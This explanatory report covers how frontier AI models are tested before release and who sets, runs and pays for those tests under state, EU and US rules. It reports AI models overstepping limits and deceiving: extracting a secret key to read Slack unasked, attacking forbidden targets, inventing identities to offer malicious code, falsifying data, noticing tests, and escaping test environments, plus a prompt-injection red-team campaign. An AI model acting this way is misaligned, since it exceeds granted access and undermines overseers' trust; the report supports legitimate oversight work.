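# Testing AI models before release: who sets the tests, who runs them and who pays

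## How are AI models tested before release today?

Pre-release testing measures what a new AI model can do, and how it behaves, before the public can use it. The leading AI companies already do a lot of this testing, mostly voluntarily and on their own terms. Lawmakers and some of the companies now propose to make it compulsory, with a regulator setting the standards, outsiders checking the work and developers paying for it.

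The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Conventions differ on which models count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art, while lawmakers usually go by the computing power used in training. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides to release it.

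### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. During training, the developer saves copies called snapshots or checkpoints, and testers may work on any of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Testers need this version because a model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test even if it knows the subject well.

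A developer's staff usually get a model before customers do. This internal deployment carries its own risks, since the model may be working on the company's own code and systems. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5.1 heavily in their daily work before its release, and the company's monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests, which can block internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff could widely use the model as a coding agent. Some models go no further than internal deployment. *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covers unreleased models, including two that the company has no plans to release.

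Public release often comes in stages too. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day and paying users got it over the following days. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has strict limits on biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser limits.

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report that describes the model's tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on training data, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about pre-release testing comes from these documents, which the developers write themselves.

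### What the tests measure

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone cause great harm, mainly with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A common biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI uses 322 of its questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. Virologists averaged 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

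A high score on this test indicates greater risk. OpenAI had set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the level that the best fifth of experts reach. Astra crossed the thresholds for three of four such biology tests, so OpenAI classed it as "High" capability in biology, a label that brings stronger safeguards. One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% on its actual answers and 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

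In other biology tests, people work with the model. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemical defence develop catastrophic scenarios with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, then grade its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median grade was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

ExploitBench, a typical test of cyberattack ability, uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has to build a working attack. OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, but the company suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.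 Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

Tests of safeguards assume that a model has dangerous knowledge and measure how hard it is to extract. Safeguards come in layers, including the model's own training to refuse and separate programs, called classifiers, that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. A tester can switch off one layer to examine the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test on Astra's successor. With the classifiers off, SecureBio asked for help evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. An early version of the model rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused all along, so testing only the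 finished product would have missed the weakness in this one layer.

Tests of conduct examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In one such test, OpenAI gives a model extremely hard hacking exercises and plants an easier route to the answer in surrounding infrastructure that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI wrote the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved on exercises from the same collection. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never attacked it and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

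### Tests, audits and the people who carry them out

All of these are tests, or evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. An audit checks a developer's claims, records and practices against a standard, and may include testing the model. An auditor might examine who can copy the model's files, or whether managers followed the company's safety policy. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous model tests cannot settle such questions, because risk also comes from a company's hardware and governance, and from models it never releases. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

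Some outside assessments fall between a test and an audit. METR, a non-profit research group that studies how far AI systems can work on their own and, in particular, automate AI research, assessed Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also had access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR concluded that the model could probably not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed researchers up. In a note reproduced in Anthropic's card, METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies, which an audit would have required.

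METR is a third-party tester, meaning a person or organization outside the developer that tests or audits its models, regardless of who pays. Such testers are still the exception. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its 5.1 models in-house, and OpenAI's card for Astra also consists largely of the company's own tests. Outside testers differ in how much they depend on the developer. A contractor does a defined job for the developer. Independent organizations such as METR and SecureBio have their own research aims but still need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely made public.

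Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British science ministry. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) lists both among the bodies that test models before release with permission from OpenAI and other companies.

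### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, the day the release began. Based on its own tests, OpenAI had classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In OpenAI's framework, this means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI rated Astra "High" in biology and below "High" in the ability to improve AI.

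OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, with Astra taking the next step in each, and used a monitoring program to look for misconduct. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one flagged case, Astra was looking into duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking the user.

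At least five outside organisations took part in the testing. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking ability. Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. With 15 tries per scenario, an estimated 8.5% succeeded, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio received an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. It recorded a virology score of 57.8%, the highest it had seen.

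AISI wrote a new test of conduct that placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, in some cases by inventing false identities and offering malicious code to open-source projects. Other AI models simulated all of the targets, so nobody was harmed. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation had found a rate of zero. The two findings are compatible, since the situations differed and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation. But someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have had a more positive view of Astra's conduct.

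Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, because the testing window was short and 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, contained remarks showing awareness of a test. AISI, also short of time, could not complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra when it works as an agent.

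Some testers get more than three days. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and filed its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The published test record for GPT-6 Astra kept changing after the model's release. OpenAI amended the Astra card several times in September, once to correct health scores that a faulty configuration had distorted. On 1 December, when the model had been on the market for three months, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2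 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026).

### Who decides

Laws in California and the European Union place some duties on developers, but developers still mostly choose the tests, who runs them and when. OpenAI set the warning lines for Astra's biology tests, with advice from outside experts on some of them, and decided which tests to retire. Anthropic judges for itself when a result crosses one of its thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company's decision on biology but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed it.

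Developers decide whether outside testers get access to their models, even when the tester is a government. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5 but did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. eWeek could not explain the difference, but there may have been a good reason, because Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after a security episode. The card for Mythos 5.2, two months later, again included a section on AISI's testing.

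Access can also come too late to be of much use. AISI could not verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. OpenAI said outside testers it had hired had confirmed the fix, but Transformer objected that the public had only the company's word for this. Governments do sometimes intervene. eWeek reported that only selected American organisations got access to Mythos 5, after a US government review.

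Any scheme for testing before release, voluntary or compulsory, has to answer five questions:

1. Who writes the test, and with it the pass mark?
2. Who runs it?
3. Who pays?
4. Who sees the result?
5. Who can stop a release?

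## Which tests and audits are already required or promised?

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to pass a regulator's test before releasing a frontier model, though China requires one for public chatbots. Three American states and the EU have passed laws that require developers to write safety plans, follow them and report on the results. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force one company's models off the market.

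| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who writes the tests | Who checks the developer's work | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developer | No outside check required | No |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary scheme, from January 2027 | Private verifiers, under state requirements | Private verifiers | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Developer | No outside check required | No |
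| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Developer | Independent auditor, once a year | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Developer, following a set procedure | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model |
| CAISI agreements and June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Government | Government | Not under these arrangements |
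| White House accord | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Undefined | Auditor hired by the developer | No |

### American state laws

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the main one is to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models' files from theft. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits on its own, and systems that escape their developers' control.

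SB 53 makes a developer's own commitments binding, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it prescribes no tests or pass marks for any of these dangers. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise little. The fines are small for companies of this size, since the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the stricter rules.

Developers run the tests and pay for them. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they need not involve any. California's Office of Emergency Services also receives unpublished information, including a quarterly summary of any assessment of risks from internal deployment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours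 if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident, but Kodama and Chen note an exception for behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. The exception spares developers from filing a report whenever such a test succeeds in provoking deception, but it also means that they need not report a worrying test result to the state as an incident.

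New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In New York, too, the developer writes the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

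Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as the New York law, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, but it is poorly suited to decisions about individual releases. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an auditor who came once a year would see most models after the public did. A company audited against a weak framework can also get a clean report.

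California has meanwhile started to build a market for outside assessment without requiring anyone to use it. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models and systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency. IVOs will have to show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, while working groups help to identify safety standards. IVOs will therefore have considerable influence over what a test contains, at least until those standards exist.

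The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expected the two laws to be a first step towards "more required or expected audits". OpenAI welcomed them too, but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally.

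### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (the Act's term for large-scale harms), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how to do this, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. The Code's safety and security chapter is the closest thing in Western law to an official procedure for testing before release.

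Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Regulators presume that a company following the Code is also complying with the Act, which spares it some paperwork and legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta declined and has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

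According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the procedure begins with the developer identifying the risks its model could pose. The developer must always consider four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model for each risk, works out how harm might occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It compares those estimates with limits it set in advance. If any risk is above its limit, the developer is supposed to add safeguards and repeat the process before releasing the model.

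The regulator has written the procedure, but developers decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees value in making them set their limits early, because they cannot then relax them to suit a launch. When it reviewed the Code in 2025, most leading developers had not defined an acceptable level of risk. But a company can comply with the Code while setting a limit that many outsiders would find far too generous, and outsiders may never learn of it. Developers need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when a model could be riskier than those already on the EU market and publication is needed to deal with the risk.

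Under the Code, a developer should also bring in qualified, independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators should get enough computing power, documents and staff to do the job and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Evaluators often got less in the second half of 2026. METR had 10 business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Neither case proves a breach, since the figure is a recommendation and other groups tested the same models. Still, these standards were due to become enforceable in August 2026, and a regulator that took the recommendation seriously would have grounds to question the shorter access.

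The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also do its own testing. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to help. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, but under Article 93 the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

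### Washington's testing agreements and the "FDA for AI"

The US government has tested models under agreements with developers since the Biden administration, when the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, reached deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that those deals date from 2024 and that the Trump administration later renegotiated them. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

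NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. The announcement doesn't mention any charge to the companies. The government chooses and runs these tests itself, so they are more independent than most of the testing reported in system cards. But the companies take part voluntarily, and the agreements don't set a standard that a model must meet.

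For a few weeks that spring, the White House considered something much stricter. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model in April, and the model's hacking ability alarmed officials. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said the administration was studying an executive order on models that could create vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that such models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States.

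The idea was dropped within the month. In late May, the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony and then abruptly cancelled it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft order overnight. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Even the draft had ruled out compulsory licensing, but it invited developers to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

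The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", selected organisations that get early access to strengthen their own defences. This period ends before public release, although news reports often describe it as the 30 days before release. The order does not deal with biological weapons or loss of control, and it states that nothing in it authorises compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

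The government has therefore written a test and kept it secret. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### How far the administration approves releases in practice

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls banned foreigners from using the models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone. The company spent weeks negotiating with officials and strengthened the models' security before returning them to the market.

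Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June, the day it had planned to release the model openly. It said publicly that the government had requested the limits.

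CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. An unnamed source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light from US government leadership. In the same report, the company's chief executive described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

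Officials may also now have a say in who gets early access. In mid-July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their most capable hacking models. CNBC's report was based on two unnamed people. The White House again said participation was voluntary.

Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in all but name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the progressive Center for American Progress argued that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. It accepted that a president might sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and called on Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review. The libertarian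 Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

The evidence from June and July supports much of this criticism. The administration made one company withdraw its models and got another to delay a launch. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that fell out with the Commerce Department, so it is hard to call its cooperation purely voluntary. But two cases within a month do not show that every frontier model needs approval. The order gives officials no power to veto a release, and export controls are a poor substitute because they restrict foreign access without specifying how to test a model.

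The White House's rules for testing AI models, which might settle the matter, remain secret. On 4 August it went over a draft of its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it had no plans to publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials finalised the framework that month, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and a month later, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner wrote that the public did not know which models the framework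 covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which depends on developers for access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to establish:

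1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

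The concern about hacking arose because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed in the preceding months that their models had got out of test environments and into systems they were not supposed to access.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. They also promised to use an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not require. A company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that has shown it can withdraw models from sale, whereas a company that breaks its published framework in California can be fined.

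In the meantime, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. The request raised concerns about whether the government's main testers could reach conclusions without political pressure.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

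| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house group to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

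The promise about the board meeting is weaker than the rest because the companies only "will aim to" hold it by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These commitments leave most of the five questions open. The companies will presumably pay the auditors they hire, and the auditors will report to the board committee, but no one has to publish the findings. The companies have not agreed what qualifies someone as an auditor, how much access an auditor gets or what counts as a failure. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline to finish. So a model can go on sale before its developer's first audit is complete. The timetable also allows a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to check.

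## What new rules have lawmakers and AI companies proposed?

Several bills in Congress would turn promises like those in the accord into legal duties. Most sponsors want someone outside the company to check frontier models and want the government to be able to stop a dangerous one. They disagree about whether officials or private firms should do the checking and whether developers should need permission for each release. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

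### Early attempts, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and that independent auditors should check them. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also proposed a licensing body.

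President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set no pass mark and gave officials no power to block a release. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

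California's legislature tried a stronger rule, SB 1047, which Sen. Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and both houses had passed by the end of August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The bill covered very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

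State lawmakers then proposed less ambitious bills, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a shift from liability towards transparency. They included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill. All three required large developers to publish their safety protocols, and the first two are now law. Federal officials worried more about overregulation than about the risks of the models, and opposed even these state bills.

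Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the political debate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, described a "remarkable shift", above all among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Most of the federal proposals now under discussion date from the months after the announcement.

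### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill

In 2025, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, and would be fined at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply.

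Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a bill under which officials would attack the models to look for weaknesses and arrange evaluations by third parties. Developers would get the findings as feedback, and the energy secretary would use them to design a permanent system of evaluation. In the meantime, developers would have to submit to the tests, but the bill sets no score that a model must reach. Waiting to set a pass mark would be sensible if the country had years to spare, since officials would first learn how to test, but it postpones the hardest decision.

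Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Much of it dealt with jobs, education and research, but the part on frontier models would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and had it license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The IVOs would have audited whether developers were obeying the law and assessed whether their safety measures were good enough (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). CAISI would also have evaluated models itself, but its own standards would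 have stayed voluntary.

The penalties were much heavier than those in state law. Developers could have owed up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasted, while the state laws cap the total for an incident at $1 million to $3 million, according to *A view from DC* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The dispute was over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggested that this could override all three state frontier laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told reporters that "a national AI standard should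 protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it worse than nothing because of preemption.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, noted that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

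The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, left deceptive behaviour off its list of incidents a developer must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that this differed from state law. The FRONTIER Act added deceptive behaviour to the list, but dropped the draft's section protecting whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to tell a regulator that a company has misled its auditor.

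### How the FRONTIER Act would work

As introduced, the bill has three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of those below. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model, at or before release, with its risk assessments and their results. The other two tiers depend on money, counted over the previous three years:

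| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Follow a published safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO to assess its safety measures continuously |

An auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, while an IVO decides whether the framework, and the safety work done under it, are good enough. For companies big enough to need an IVO, this addresses a weakness of the Illinois law, under which a company with a weak plan can pass its audit by following that plan.

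Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the IVOs. Developers would choose the risk thresholds in their frameworks. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. The IVO would then judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight,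 and a model escaping control.

An IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it found a problem, the process would run as follows:

1. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations.
2. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report by then.

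This process does not delay launches, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could both have come out between two regular reports. An IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days if it decided that a new model's abilities had made its last verdict out of date. Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking might well have led to such a report. The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time, but the developer could still release the model while the IVO was working.

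The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's release, its use inside the company or its development if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding and renews it. A developer can demand a quick hearing and go to court. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day.

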